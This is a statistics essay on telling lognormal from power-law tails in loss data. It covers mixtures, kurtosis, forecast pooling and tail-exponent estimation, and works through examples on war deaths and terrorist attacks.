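Each tenfold increase in the loss adds ln 10/σ² to the local exponent, which is 1.47 for σ = 1.25, 0.58 for σ = 2 and 0.20 for σ = 3.4. When σ is large, the curve bends so little that it looks straight on a log-log plot. Mitzenmacher explains this in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* by expanding ln f as a quadratic in ln x. The squared term has the coefficient −1/(2σ²), so a large σ keeps it small over several orders of magnitude.

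In *Gibrat's law for cities*, Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009) write the lognormal density as a constant times x^(−1−a(x)), with an "apparent exponent" a(x) = (ln x − 2μ)/2σ². For σ = 3.4, a(x) changes by no more than 0.3 when x grows by a factor of 1,000. This figure understates how much the density curves on log-log axes. On those axes, 1 + a(x) is the average steepness between a loss of one unit and a loss of x, so it changes half as fast as the steepness at x, and it depends on whether the unit is a dollar or a million dollars. The local exponent doesn't depend on the unit, and it rises by 0.6 over the same range.

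Even a slight bend matters in extrapolation, because the logarithm of the error grows with the square of the distance on a log scale. Suppose an analyst extends the tangent to a lognormal density on log-log axes, which assumes a power law from that loss onward. At a loss 10^d times larger, the line is too high by a factor of exp((d ln 10)²/2σ²). For σ = 3.4, this factor is 1.26 at ten times the loss, an error few data sets could reveal. It is 7.9 at a thousand times the loss and about 3,800 at a million times.

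The exponent of the power law that a lognormal resembles depends on where the data lie. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, showed that a lognormal with a large dispersion resembles a 1/x density, and *The invariances of power law size distributions* (2016) likewise gives its limiting log-log slope as −1. This is the slope at the median, which corresponds to α = 0. A lognormal resembles a power law with α = 1 only for losses around e^(σ²) times the median. For σ = 2 that is 55 times the median, which about 2% of losses exceed. For σ = 3.4 it is about 105,000 times the median, which only one loss in 3,000 exceeds. A small record is therefore unlikely to show a lognormal that is both very straight on a log-log plot and close to α = 1.

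Values of σ as high as 3.4 also seem uncommon. In *Are human interactivity times lognormal?*, Blenn and Van Mieghem (2016) collected published lognormal fits, mostly for durations such as disease incubation and phone calls, and found σ between 0.35 and 3.2. They caution that the curve visibly bends on log-log axes even near σ = 3.

Coarse records can hide the bend. Blenn and Van Mieghem studied the time between new followers on the news site Digg, which fits a lognormal with μ = 10.45 and σ = 2.75 when measured in seconds. Its density peaks at about 18 seconds, where the local exponent is zero. When they grouped the same data by the hour, the rise and the peak both fell within the first bin and were no longer visible. The remaining data could be mistaken for a power law with a density exponent of 1.57, or α = 0.57. Rounding losses to the nearest million dollars could remove the same evidence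 from a loss database.

A log-log plot that looks straight is weak evidence for a power law. *Power Law Tails in Log Normal Data* (Maclachlan, 2011) draws 1,000 points from a lognormal and fits a straight line to the logarithms of size and rank. When the fit includes only the top percentiles, the line often explains over 98% of the variation.

Studies of city sizes can reach different answers to the same question. In *Truncated lognormal distributions and scaling in the size of naturally defined population clusters*, Corral, Udina and Arcaute (2019) grouped the 7.6 million inhabitants of Catalonia into clusters by where they live. The distribution of cluster sizes covers six orders of magnitude and looks close to straight on log-log axes. But a lognormal fits it from a few dozen people up to the largest cluster, of more than a million, while a power law fits only over a limited range at the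 top.

An earlier study fitted a lognormal with μ = 7.28 and σ = 1.75 to American cities of all sizes. Under that fit, (ln x − μ)/σ² would rise from 0.63 at 10,000 inhabitants to 2.1 at 1 million. Malevergne and colleagues instead found a steady α of about 1.4 among the 1,000 or so largest cities. A formal test favoured the Pareto for those cities and the lognormal for smaller ones. A lognormal fitted to all the cities would therefore underestimate the probability of a very large one.

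### Comparing two models at a given loss

In practice, an analyst would fit both families to the same losses, which brings the crossover closer. *Keep It Real* (2017), a paper on operational losses such as the legal costs of an investment bank, models losses above a threshold with either a power law or a lognormal. Above a shared threshold, both survival functions start at 1. If the worked case is restricted to losses above 100, the comparison becomes

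Q(ln x / 2)/Q(ln 100 / 2) = (100/x)²

The crossover then drops from 1.76 million to about 33,000. About one in 110,000 of the losses above the threshold exceeds that level. In the opening example, where the Pareto and the lognormal agree at $10 million and $100 million, the crossover is exactly $100 million. Between those two losses, the local exponent of the lognormal's survival function rises from 0.80 to 1.21, while the Pareto's stays at 1, so the two models are hard to tell apart in that range and separate above it.

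A comparison should therefore start from the loss size that matters to the decision. Suppose the unit in the worked case is $1 million, the original parameters apply, and an insurer wants the probability of a loss above $1 billion. The lognormal gives 2.8×10⁻⁴ and the Pareto 10⁻⁶. With twenty events a year, such a loss would occur about once in 180 years under the lognormal and once in 50,000 years under the Pareto. An insurer that chose the Pareto to be cautious, because its tail is heavier, would understate the risk by a factor of 276.

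The comparison is much the same for total losses over a year, because for large enough losses, adding up the events multiplies both probabilities by about the same number. Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, found this in simulated sums of ten draws from each of these two distributions.

The next step is to find the largest solution of S₁(x) = S₂(x), which here is $1.76 trillion. The $1 billion loss is far below this, so the limiting order doesn't answer the insurer's question. For losses above $1.76 trillion, the limiting order correctly shows which model gives the higher probability, but the insurer still has to calculate both probabilities to learn how far apart they are. Both may also be too small to matter. At twenty events a year, a loss above $1.76 trillion occurs about once in 155 billion years under either model.

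## Mixtures of Gaussians, pooled forecasts and averaged models

An analyst who can't decide between two tail models can average them, and forecasters who disagree can average their forecasts. Either average is a mixture, like the mixture of ordinary and serious events in the three-model example. Some mixtures have a tail no heavier than a Gaussian's, while others have a power-law tail even though all their components are thin-tailed.

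### Why a finite Gaussian mixture keeps a Gaussian tail

Suppose a fraction w_i of events comes from a Gaussian with mean m_i, standard deviation s_i and density φ_i. The density of the mixture is f(x) = Σ w_i φ_i(x). Let k be the component with the largest standard deviation or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest mean. For any other component i,

ln(φ_i(x)/φ_k(x)) = ½(1/s_k² − 1/s_i²)x² + (m_i/s_i² − m_k/s_k²)x + constant

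If s_i is smaller than s_k, the coefficient of x² is negative. If the two are equal, the squared term vanishes and the coefficient of x is negative, because m_i is smaller than m_k. Either way φ_i/φ_k goes to zero, so f/(w_k φ_k) goes to 1. The ratio of the survival functions has the same limit:

S(x) / [w_k Q((x − m_k)/s_k)] → 1

Far enough out, the mixture is therefore a single Gaussian multiplied by the constant w_k. Its tail is lighter than that of every exponential, for any weights and any finite number of components. The proof also covers half-Gaussians, whose densities have the same form.

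The component that dominates the tail can have a much lower mean than the others. *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes* gives the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and variance 1 and the other with mean −2 and variance 10. The second Gaussian produces about 98% of the values above 3.

A finite mixture can still look like a power law over a long range. Take five half-Gaussians with standard deviations of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and make each one a tenth as common as the one before:

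| Loss exceeded | Probability |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.038 |
| $100 million | 0.0038 |
| $1 billion | 3.7×10⁻⁴ |
| $10 billion | 2.9×10⁻⁵ |
| $100 billion | 1.4×10⁻²⁷ |

From $10 million to $10 billion, losses become roughly ten times as rare with each tenfold increase in size, as under a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The next tenfold increase, to $100 billion, makes them about 10²² times as rare, because the widest component has a standard deviation of only $10 billion. A record of losses that ended at $10 billion would contain almost no sign of this drop.

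### Gaussians in dollars and Gaussians in log-dollars

Analysts often fit a Gaussian mixture to the logarithms of losses because the raw values are skewed. The proof then applies to ln x, so the logarithm of the loss has a Gaussian tail and the loss has a lognormal tail, with the largest σ of any component.

Suppose 90% of events are lognormal with a median of $1 million and σ = 1, and 10% are lognormal with a median of $10 million and σ = 1.5. About one event in 9,300 then costs more than $1 billion. Under the three-model example's mixture of half-Gaussians in dollars, the probability of such a loss is about 5×10⁻²⁵. Both are two-component Gaussian mixtures, the first in log dollars and the second in dollars, so readers can't tell anything about the tail until a paper states the scale.

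### Kurtosis and outliers

Kurtosis is a common way to summarize tail weight in a single number. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for every Gaussian. Many authors report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

Consider the mixture 0.99 N(0, 1) + 0.01 N(0, 100), where the second number in each bracket is the variance. Its variance is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and its fourth moment is 3 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 100²) = 302.97. The kurtosis is 302.97/1.99², or about 76. A Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of only 6. However, the mixture has a Gaussian tail, and the Student-t has a power-law tail with α = 6:

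| Value exceeded | Gaussian mixture | Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 2.9×10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 2.9×10⁻⁹ | 2.1×10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 8×10⁻²⁶ | 3.4×10⁻¹¹ |

The two probabilities cross at about 51, where both are near 2 in a billion. Ranking the distributions by kurtosis gives the wrong order beyond that point but the right order at 10, where the mixture's probability is 55 times the other distribution's.

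*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that excess kurtosis equals the variance of Z² minus 2, where Z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. It rises when probability moves away from the two points one standard deviation either side of the mean, whether outwards into the tails or inwards to the centre. It can therefore be very large even for a bounded variable. For example, a variable that equals −a or a with probability p each, and is otherwise zero, has an excess kurtosis of (1 − 6p)/(2p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

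The same work gives an example of the opposite error. A mixture of 99.9% uniform distribution on [−1, 1] and 0.1% Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) has an excess kurtosis of about −1, lower than any Gaussian's. But four units from the centre, its density is about 310,000 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. For a power law with α of 4 or less, the fourth moment is usually infinite, so kurtosis doesn't exist, although it can still be calculated for any sample of losses.

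The statistician Peter Westfall defends kurtosis as a measure of tails in another sense, the tendency to produce values many standard deviations from the mean. The mixture above has the heavier tail in that sense. This may be the more useful comparison for an insurer concerned with losses well below the crossover point, but it doesn't help with extrapolating past that point.

Counting outliers has a similar weakness. Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018), in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*, simulated 5,000 draws from a two-Gaussian mixture in which about 5% of draws had ten times the standard deviation of the rest. About 1.1% of the draws, or roughly 56, should fall more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with about one in 1.7 million for a single Gaussian. The histogram looked heavy-tailed, even though the mixture's tail is Gaussian. They also proved that for a broad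 class of power laws with infinite variance, the share of observations more than any fixed number of sample standard deviations from the sample mean goes to zero as the sample grows. The largest losses inflate the standard deviation, so few losses are many standard deviations from the mean.

### Continuous mixtures

In the five-component example, the resemblance to a power law ended at the largest standard deviation. A continuous mixture need not have a largest standard deviation. Each loss comes from a Gaussian or exponential whose standard deviation, or other scale parameter, is drawn anew from a distribution called the mixing distribution.

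An inverse-gamma variance turns a Gaussian into a Student-t. In that case the precision β, which is one divided by the variance, has a gamma distribution. If the gamma has shape ν/2 and rate ν/2, averaging the Gaussian density over β gives

f(x) ∝ ∫ β^(1/2) e^(−βx²/2) · β^(ν/2−1) e^(−νβ/2) dβ ∝ (ν + x²)^(−(ν+1)/2)

This is the Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom, and its tail exponent is α = ν.

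For an exponential loss with rate λ, the survival function is e^(−λx). If λ varies between events and has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, then

S(x) = E[e^(−λx)] = (1 + x/b)^(−a)

That is a Pareto shifted to start at zero, with α = a. It is also the generalized Pareto form with ξ = 1/a.

Not every spread of scales produces a power law. If the variance of a Gaussian is exponentially distributed with mean m, the average is

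f(x) = e^(−|x|√(2/m)) / √(2m)

This is a Laplace distribution, and its tail is only exponential. For a loss of size x from a component with variance v, the density contains the factor exp(−x²/(2v) − v/m). Raising v increases the first term in the exponent and decreases the second, so the factor is largest at v = x√(m/2), where the exponent is −x√(2/m). Variances around x², which would make the loss ordinary, are too rare to matter.

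These tails differ greatly even when the average variance is the same. When it is 1.5, the probability of exceeding 10 is about 1.6×10⁻¹⁶ for a plain Gaussian, 5×10⁻⁶ with an exponential variance, and 2.9×10⁻⁵ with the inverse-gamma variance of the Student-t with 6 degrees of freedom. The probability of exceeding 50 is 4×10⁻²⁶ with the exponential variance and about 2×10⁻⁹ for the Student-t.

### The condition on the mixing distribution

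A mixture over scales is the same thing as a product. Write the loss as X = R·Z, where R is the random scale and Z is an independent draw from the unscaled distribution. Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) restates, covers the case in which R is a power law with exponent α. If Z is non-negative and has a finite moment of some order above α, X is also a power law with exponent α, and

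Pr(RZ > x)/Pr(R > x) → E[Z^α]

According to *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026), the lemma requires only a finite moment of order α when the tail of R is a constant times x^(−α). Half-Gaussians and exponentials have finite moments of every order, so the lemma always applies to them. If the variance has tail exponent α/2, the standard deviation has tail exponent α, and therefore so does the loss.

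Conversely, the loss can't be a power law if all moments of the scale are finite, as they are when the variance is exponential. This is because E[Xⁿ] = E[Rⁿ]·E[Zⁿ], so the loss has an infinite moment exactly when the scale does. A lognormal scale also has only finite moments, and it gives the loss a tail close to the lognormal.

Powers and Xu prove a version of this condition for losses with an exponential or gamma distribution whose scale θ varies between policyholders. For an exponential, θ is the mean. If the mixing density g(θ) doesn't oscillate indefinitely, the mixture has an infinite moment if and only if θ^(1+ρ) g(θ) goes to infinity for some positive ρ. An example in their introduction contradicts this condition by concluding that an insurer whose policyholders have exponentially distributed mean losses has overall losses that are Pareto with α = 1. That result requires the *rate*,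 1/θ, to be exponentially distributed. With exponentially distributed means, the loss is a product of two exponentials, which has a stretched-exponential tail close to e^(−2√x). If the varying parameter averages 1, the probability of a loss above 100 is about 0.01 when the rate varies and 10⁻⁸ when the mean does.

The condition can also be stated in terms of rates or precisions near zero, which correspond to the largest scales. Touchette and Beck's *Asymptotics of superstatistics* studies the average of e^(−βE) over a varying β, where in physics E is an energy and β an inverse temperature. If the density of β behaves like β^γ near zero, the average falls like E^(−γ−1) for large E, regardless of the density elsewhere. For an exponential loss, this gives α = γ + 1. For a Gaussian loss, E is x²/2 and the Gaussian density has an extra factor of √β, so α = 2γ + 2.

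Touchette and Beck also find that components with β near γ/E dominate the average for large E, so a larger loss typically comes from a component with a larger scale. In a finite mixture, the widest component dominates for all sufficiently large losses. Their approximation fails when the density of β is a positive constant at zero. They conclude that the average stops falling in that case, but direct integration shows that the rule still holds. For example, a rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 gives an average of exactly 1/(1 + x).

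That case matters for a second argument by Klebanov and Volchenkova. They divide a Gaussian by an independent variable A with density c/(1 + a)^(c+1), and claim that raising c makes the tail heavier while making values beyond five standard deviations rarer. They take this as evidence that outliers and heavy tails are inversely related. But the density of A is positive at zero for every c, so the ratio always has a tail exponent of 1 and infinite variance. It therefore has no finite standard deviation with which to define outliers.

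A power law produced by mixing Gaussians of different scales extends only as far as the scales do, and real scales usually have an upper limit. *Power-law distribution from superposition of normal distributions* draws the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, restricted to positive values, from power laws with upper and lower bounds. The resulting distribution generally follows a power law over a range of values, though not if the standard deviation is fixed above the largest possible mean. Beyond the upper bounds, the tail must be Gaussian again.

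### Averaging forecasts and models

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take a weighted average of their densities, called a linear pool:

f(x) = Σ w_i f_i(x), with weights that add up to 1

The survival functions average in the same way. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the formula is the same as the one for averaging over models, with w_i as the probability that model i is correct.

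A linear pool is a finite mixture, so its heaviest-tailed member determines its far tail. If that member is h, with weight w_h, the pool's survival function S(x) is at least w_h S_h(x), and the other members' contributions become negligible relative to this term as x grows. The tail of a mixture of power laws therefore has the smallest exponent among its components. *Heavy-Tailed NGG Mixture Models* (2022) shows that this also holds for some mixtures with infinitely many components.

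Suppose an analyst gives 10% weight to the Pareto and 90% to the lognormal from the three-model example:

| Loss exceeded | Linear pool | Share from the Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 4.4×10⁻⁴ | 23% |
| $10 billion | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 69% |
| $100 billion | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| $1 trillion | 1.0×10⁻⁷ | over 99.9% |

The two models contribute equally to the forecast at a loss of about $4.6 billion. Cutting the Pareto's weight to 1% raises that point to only about $37 billion. At $1 trillion, the forecast is almost exactly the Pareto's weight times its probability, so changing the weight tenfold changes the forecast about tenfold. The analyst's confidence in the lognormal affects the forecast there mainly by limiting the weight left for the Pareto.

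Past losses should change the weights, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under its model. If the analyst knew only that none of 100 past events exceeded $1 billion, the Pareto's weight would fall from 10% to about 9.5%. A single event costing $10 billion would raise it to about 51%.

Averaging models differs from mixing kinds of event, even though the formula for one loss is the same. If the analyst is unsure which model is right, all losses come from the same unknown model, whereas if 10% of events are of a heavy-tailed kind, each event has its own chance of being one. A large enough record of such a mixture reveals the heavy-tailed kind, but collecting it can take a long time. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) studies a share ε of power-law losses, with tail exponent α, among losses with survival function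 exp(−λx^τ). The largest of n losses typically comes from the power law only when nε is much larger than (ln n)^(α/τ). For α = τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, nε is 1 and (ln n)^(α/τ) is 6.9 at a thousand events, and they are 100 and 11.5 at a hundred thousand. A record of a thousand losses could therefore show little sign of the component that determines the far tail.

### Geometric pooling

A geometric pool, also called a logarithmic or log-linear pool, multiplies the densities instead of adding them:

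f(x) = c · Π f_i(x)^(w_i)

The constant c makes the total probability 1. For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling amounts to averaging the forecasters' log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who puts an event at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50%. With equal weights, the geometric pool is about 3% and the linear pool is about 25%.

The member with the lightest tail now determines the family of the pool's tail. With weight w on the lognormal and 1 − w on the Pareto, the logarithm of the pooled density contains the term −w(ln x)²/2σ², and the other terms grow no faster than ln x. The tail is therefore lognormal with standard deviation σ/√w. For w = 0.9, σ rises from 2.204 to 2.323. Even a 10% weight on the lognormal would leave a lognormal tail, with σ = 6.97. Pooling two power laws gives a power law whose exponent is the weighted average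 of theirs, whereas the tail of a linear pool would have the smaller exponent. Adding the mixture of half-Gaussians from the three-model example to the pool, with a weight of one third, would make the tail Gaussian.

The next table pools the Pareto and the lognormal above $10 million, a loss that both models exceed with probability 0.1, again with 10% weight on the Pareto:

| Loss exceeded | Lognormal alone | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
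|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.00997 | 0.01 |
| $1 billion | 3.7×10⁻⁴ | 4.1×10⁻⁴ | 4.4×10⁻⁴ |
| $10 billion | 5.0×10⁻⁶ | 6.6×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁵ |
| $1 trillion | 4×10⁻¹¹ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0×10⁻⁷ |

The choice of pooling rule matters little at $1 billion. At $1 trillion it changes the probability by a factor of about a thousand.

### The case for each rule

If all forecasters update on the same evidence with the same likelihoods, updating and then pooling geometrically gives the same result as pooling geometrically and then updating. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, among rules that set the pooled density at x using only the forecasters' densities at x, only geometric pools with weights adding up to 1 have this property. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks it, but a linear average of models has it if the analyst also updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as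 above.

A second argument concerns forecasters who have seen different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people with the same prior beliefs about a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which points to a fair coin. A linear pool of their beliefs about the coin's bias has two peaks, near 0.3 and 0.7, while a geometric pool has one at 0.5. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) proves more generally that, with a common prior, geometric pooling can match full Bayesian updating on the forecasters' opinions, which linear pooling can't do except in trivial cases.

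*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also cites work by Satopää and colleagues in which geometric pooling typically outperformed linear pooling on real forecasts. It suggests that the reason may be that geometric pooling gives more weight to low probabilities. Losses expected once in thousands of years happen too rarely for the same test.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out limits of geometric pooling while looking for better arguments in its favour. In the coin example, the pool is only as confident as if the two people had seen 100 tosses in total, not 200. If their priors differ, the pool also mixes those priors, even when one person only wants the other's evidence. The result also depends on how the forecasters divide up the possibilities.

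How the possibilities are divided has a large effect on the result of pooling loss models. Without the $10 million threshold, the geometric pool of the Pareto and the lognormal gives a 0.23 chance of exceeding $10 million, although both models give 0.1. The Pareto has zero density below $1 million, so the pool does too, and the probability that the lognormal placed below $1 million moves to larger losses. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes this behaviour as "pessimistic (and even dictatorial)", since an outcome has zero probability in the pool if any one model gives it zero probability.

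A linear pool avoids this because its probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. If every member gives the same probability of a $10 million loss, so does the pool, even if the members differ on smaller losses. Linear pooling also follows from the law of total probability when exactly one model is correct and each model's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. The disadvantage is that a single heavy-tailed member dominates the far tail, however small its weight. Any positive weight on the Pareto with α = 1 makes the pooled expected loss infinite.

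The choice between a linear and a geometric pool depends on the reason for a very low probability. If a forecaster gives a trillion-dollar loss a probability of 4×10⁻¹¹ because of specific knowledge, such as a limit on what a system can reach, a geometric pool makes good use of that knowledge. The lognormal's 4×10⁻¹¹ comes only from extending a formula fitted to losses of $10 million and $100 million by four orders of magnitude, so it shouldn't override the Pareto's estimate. The linear pool is therefore the better default for averaging over model families, and analysts who use it should also report the weight on the heaviest-tailed family.

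## Estimating exponents and telling families apart from few large losses

In a pooled forecast, the weight and exponent of the heaviest-tailed model should both depend on past losses. Only the losses in the tail carry much information about either, and there are usually few of them. The standard methods work well on large samples, but with a few dozen large losses they leave the probability of an extreme loss uncertain by orders of magnitude.

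### Estimating the tail exponent

Maximum likelihood chooses the α that makes the observed losses most probable. For n losses above x_min, the log-likelihood of a Pareto is

n ln α + nα ln x_min − (α + 1) Σ ln x_i

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α̂ = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

The Hill estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimate of a Pareto distribution's tail exponent, α. If losses above x_min follow a Pareto distribution, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the estimate α̂ is one divided by the average of these logarithms. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak gives a standard error of about α̂/√n, where n is the number of losses above x_min.

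Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10 million: $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $150 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 5.38, so α̂ = 5/5.38 = 0.93, with a standard error of 0.42. The largest loss accounts for half of that sum. If it had been $1.5 billion, α̂ would have been 0.65.

The estimate is too high on average by a factor of n/(n − 1), or about 4% for 25 losses. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates. They also warn against the common shortcut of fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram. On 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 1.5, maximum likelihood gave 1.50 ± 0.02. Lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave 0.39 ± 0.05 and 0.19 ± 0.02, with error estimates far too small to reflect the bias.

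When the values are whole numbers, such as deaths or losses rounded to the nearest million dollars, the formula needs x_min − 0.5 in place of x_min. With this correction, the estimate is accurate to within about 1% if x_min is 6 or more.

### What 25 losses can show

Suppose an analyst has 25 losses above $10 million and estimates α̂ = 1. The standard error is 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. The probability that a loss above the threshold is at least 1,000 times the threshold, here $10 billion, is 1,000^(−α). That is 0.016 if α is 0.6 and 0.00006 if α is 1.4. If two losses a year exceed $10 million, a loss of at least $10 billion happens about once in 32 years with α = 0.6 and once in 7,900 years with α = 1.4.

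The normal approximation behind this interval isn't to blame for its width. An exact calculation gives 0.65 to 1.43, which is hardly narrower.

On a logarithmic scale, the error in the estimated probability grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. At a loss 10^d times the threshold, the 95% interval extends about 1.96·d·α̂/√n powers of ten in each direction. For d = 3 and α̂ = 1, it takes about 35 losses to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten either way, and about 380 to estimate it to within a factor of two.

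One new loss can also change the forecast a lot. If the 26th loss is $10 billion, α̂ falls from 1 to 0.81, and the estimated probability that a loss is at least that large rises from 0.001 to 0.0036.

Comparing the exponents of two sources of loss is harder still. If the estimates are 1.0 and 1.4, each from n tail losses, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.4²)/√n = 1.72/√n. It becomes significant at the 5% level only when n reaches about 70. If the true exponents are 1.0 and 1.4, a study with about 70 tail losses per source has only an even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, each source needs about 145.

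All these figures assume independent losses. Ten losses caused by one faulty model update provide less information about α than ten unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty would be larger if losses shared a cause.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold keeps more losses and so reduces the standard error, but it biases the estimate if the power law doesn't hold that far down. Raising the threshold avoids this bias but discards data. Clauset and colleagues simulated samples of 2,500 values that followed a power law only above 100. The error in their estimate of α grew quickly as they lowered the threshold below 100 and only slowly as they raised it above 100, so it is safer to set the threshold too high than too low.

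Analysts often choose the threshold from a Hill plot, which shows α̂ for every possible threshold. They look for the point beyond which the estimate stays stable. Under a lognormal, it never does. For the lognormal in the three-model example, the Hill estimate from an unlimited number of losses would be:

| Threshold | Hill estimate | Share of events above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.63 | 41% |
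| $10 million | 0.96 | 10% |
| $100 million | 1.34 | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1.75 | 0.04% |

An analyst who used the $10 million threshold would find an exponent very close to the Pareto's α = 1. The rise in the exponent from row to row is the sign of a lognormal, but with 25 losses the standard error is about half the change between rows. Each higher threshold also leaves only a fraction of the losses to estimate from.

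Some analysts in finance avoid choosing a threshold by keeping a fixed number of the largest losses, such as a tenth of the sample or the square root of the sample size. Clauset and colleagues prefer a rule based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. They fit a power law above each candidate threshold and keep the threshold with the smallest distance. The distance tends to grow when the threshold is too low, because the power law fits badly, and when it is too high, because the few remaining points scatter widely around the curve. In their deliberately difficult tests, the rule worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail.

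The formula α̂/√n leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. An analyst can include it with a bootstrap, which involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, estimating the threshold and α again, and repeating this thousands of times. *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (Gillespie, 2014) describes software for doing this and recommends plotting the two estimates against each other because they are often strongly dependent.

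### Testing a power law against its rivals

The Hill formula returns an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add two tests to the estimate.

The first is a test of fit. The analyst measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted power law, then generates many artificial data sets. In these, values above the threshold come from the fitted power law, and values below it are drawn at random from the real data. The analyst fits a power law to each artificial data set and measures the distance between the two. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 artificial data sets to get p right to two decimal places.

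A high p-value is weak support for a power law when the sample is small. With 100 values or fewer, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 even for samples drawn from an exponential distribution.

The second test compares the power law with a rival, with both fitted above the same threshold. It adds up the differences in log-density over all n losses:

R = Σ [ln f₁(x_i) − ln f₂(x_i)]

A positive R favours the first model. The test checks whether the sign of R could be due to chance by dividing R by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If the result is unusually far from zero for a draw from a standard Gaussian, the sign is reliable. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

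An inconclusive test means that the data can't separate the two models. It doesn't show that the power law is correct, and Clauset and colleagues point out that the choice of model still matters for extrapolation.

This result is expected for small samples. Suppose losses above $10 million really follow the lognormal in the three-model example. Each loss then adds, on average, only about 0.011 to the lognormal's log-likelihood advantage over the best-fitting Pareto. With 25 losses, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lognormal is typically about 1.3. A ratio of ten requires about 200 losses above $10 million, or 2,000 events in all.

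The reverse case is worse, because a lognormal can imitate any Pareto above a threshold. As μ falls and σ rises with (ln x_min − μ)/σ² held equal to α, the lognormal above x_min approaches a Pareto with exponent α. An unrestricted lognormal therefore never fits appreciably worse than the Pareto, and the test can favour the power law only if the fitting software limits μ and σ. An analyst with a large sample will find it more useful to ask how much curvature the data allow than which family is true.

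Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. The power law passed the test of fit for 17 of them, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads. They called the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, where almost 3,000 words lie in the tail. Even for these words, Gillespie found no significant difference in fit between the power law and a lognormal (p = 0.68).

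When statistical tests can't distinguish between two models, Clauset and colleagues advise looking at the mechanism that produces the data. An analyst without a convincing mechanism should keep both models in the forecast.

### War deaths

Wars have a long record and vary enormously in size. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

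*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted a power law to the battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The fitted threshold was 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars in the tail. The estimated exponent was α = 0.53 ± 0.07, and because α is below 1, the fitted model has an infinite mean. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p = 0.78).

The evidence against other families is weaker. In their earlier work, Clauset and colleagues measured 115 wars over nearly two centuries by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the warring countries, with about 70 wars in the tail. They could rule out an exponential, but the comparisons with a lognormal (p = 0.46) and a stretched exponential (p = 0.44) were inconclusive.

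Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years at 0.43 ± 0.01. That margin is far too narrow if it is meant to cover the uncertainty in the exponent α. With a new war every 1.91 years and 51 of every 95 wars above the threshold, the chance is 0.74 if α is 0.39 and 0.14 if α is 0.67. Both values of α lie within its 95% interval.

When large events are rare, it is also hard to tell whether the process that produces them has changed. Wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The lower rate would have to continue for about another 100 years for the difference to become statistically significant.

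### Terrorist attacks

The record of terrorism is much larger. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, about 1,100 of which killed at least ten people. They asked how likely a record of this length was to include an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data.

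They first removed that attack, which left a 2007 bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest. They then drew bootstrap samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail model to each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would reach 2,749 deaths. The average over 10,000 samples was their estimate:

| Tail model | Probability per attack | At least one in 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
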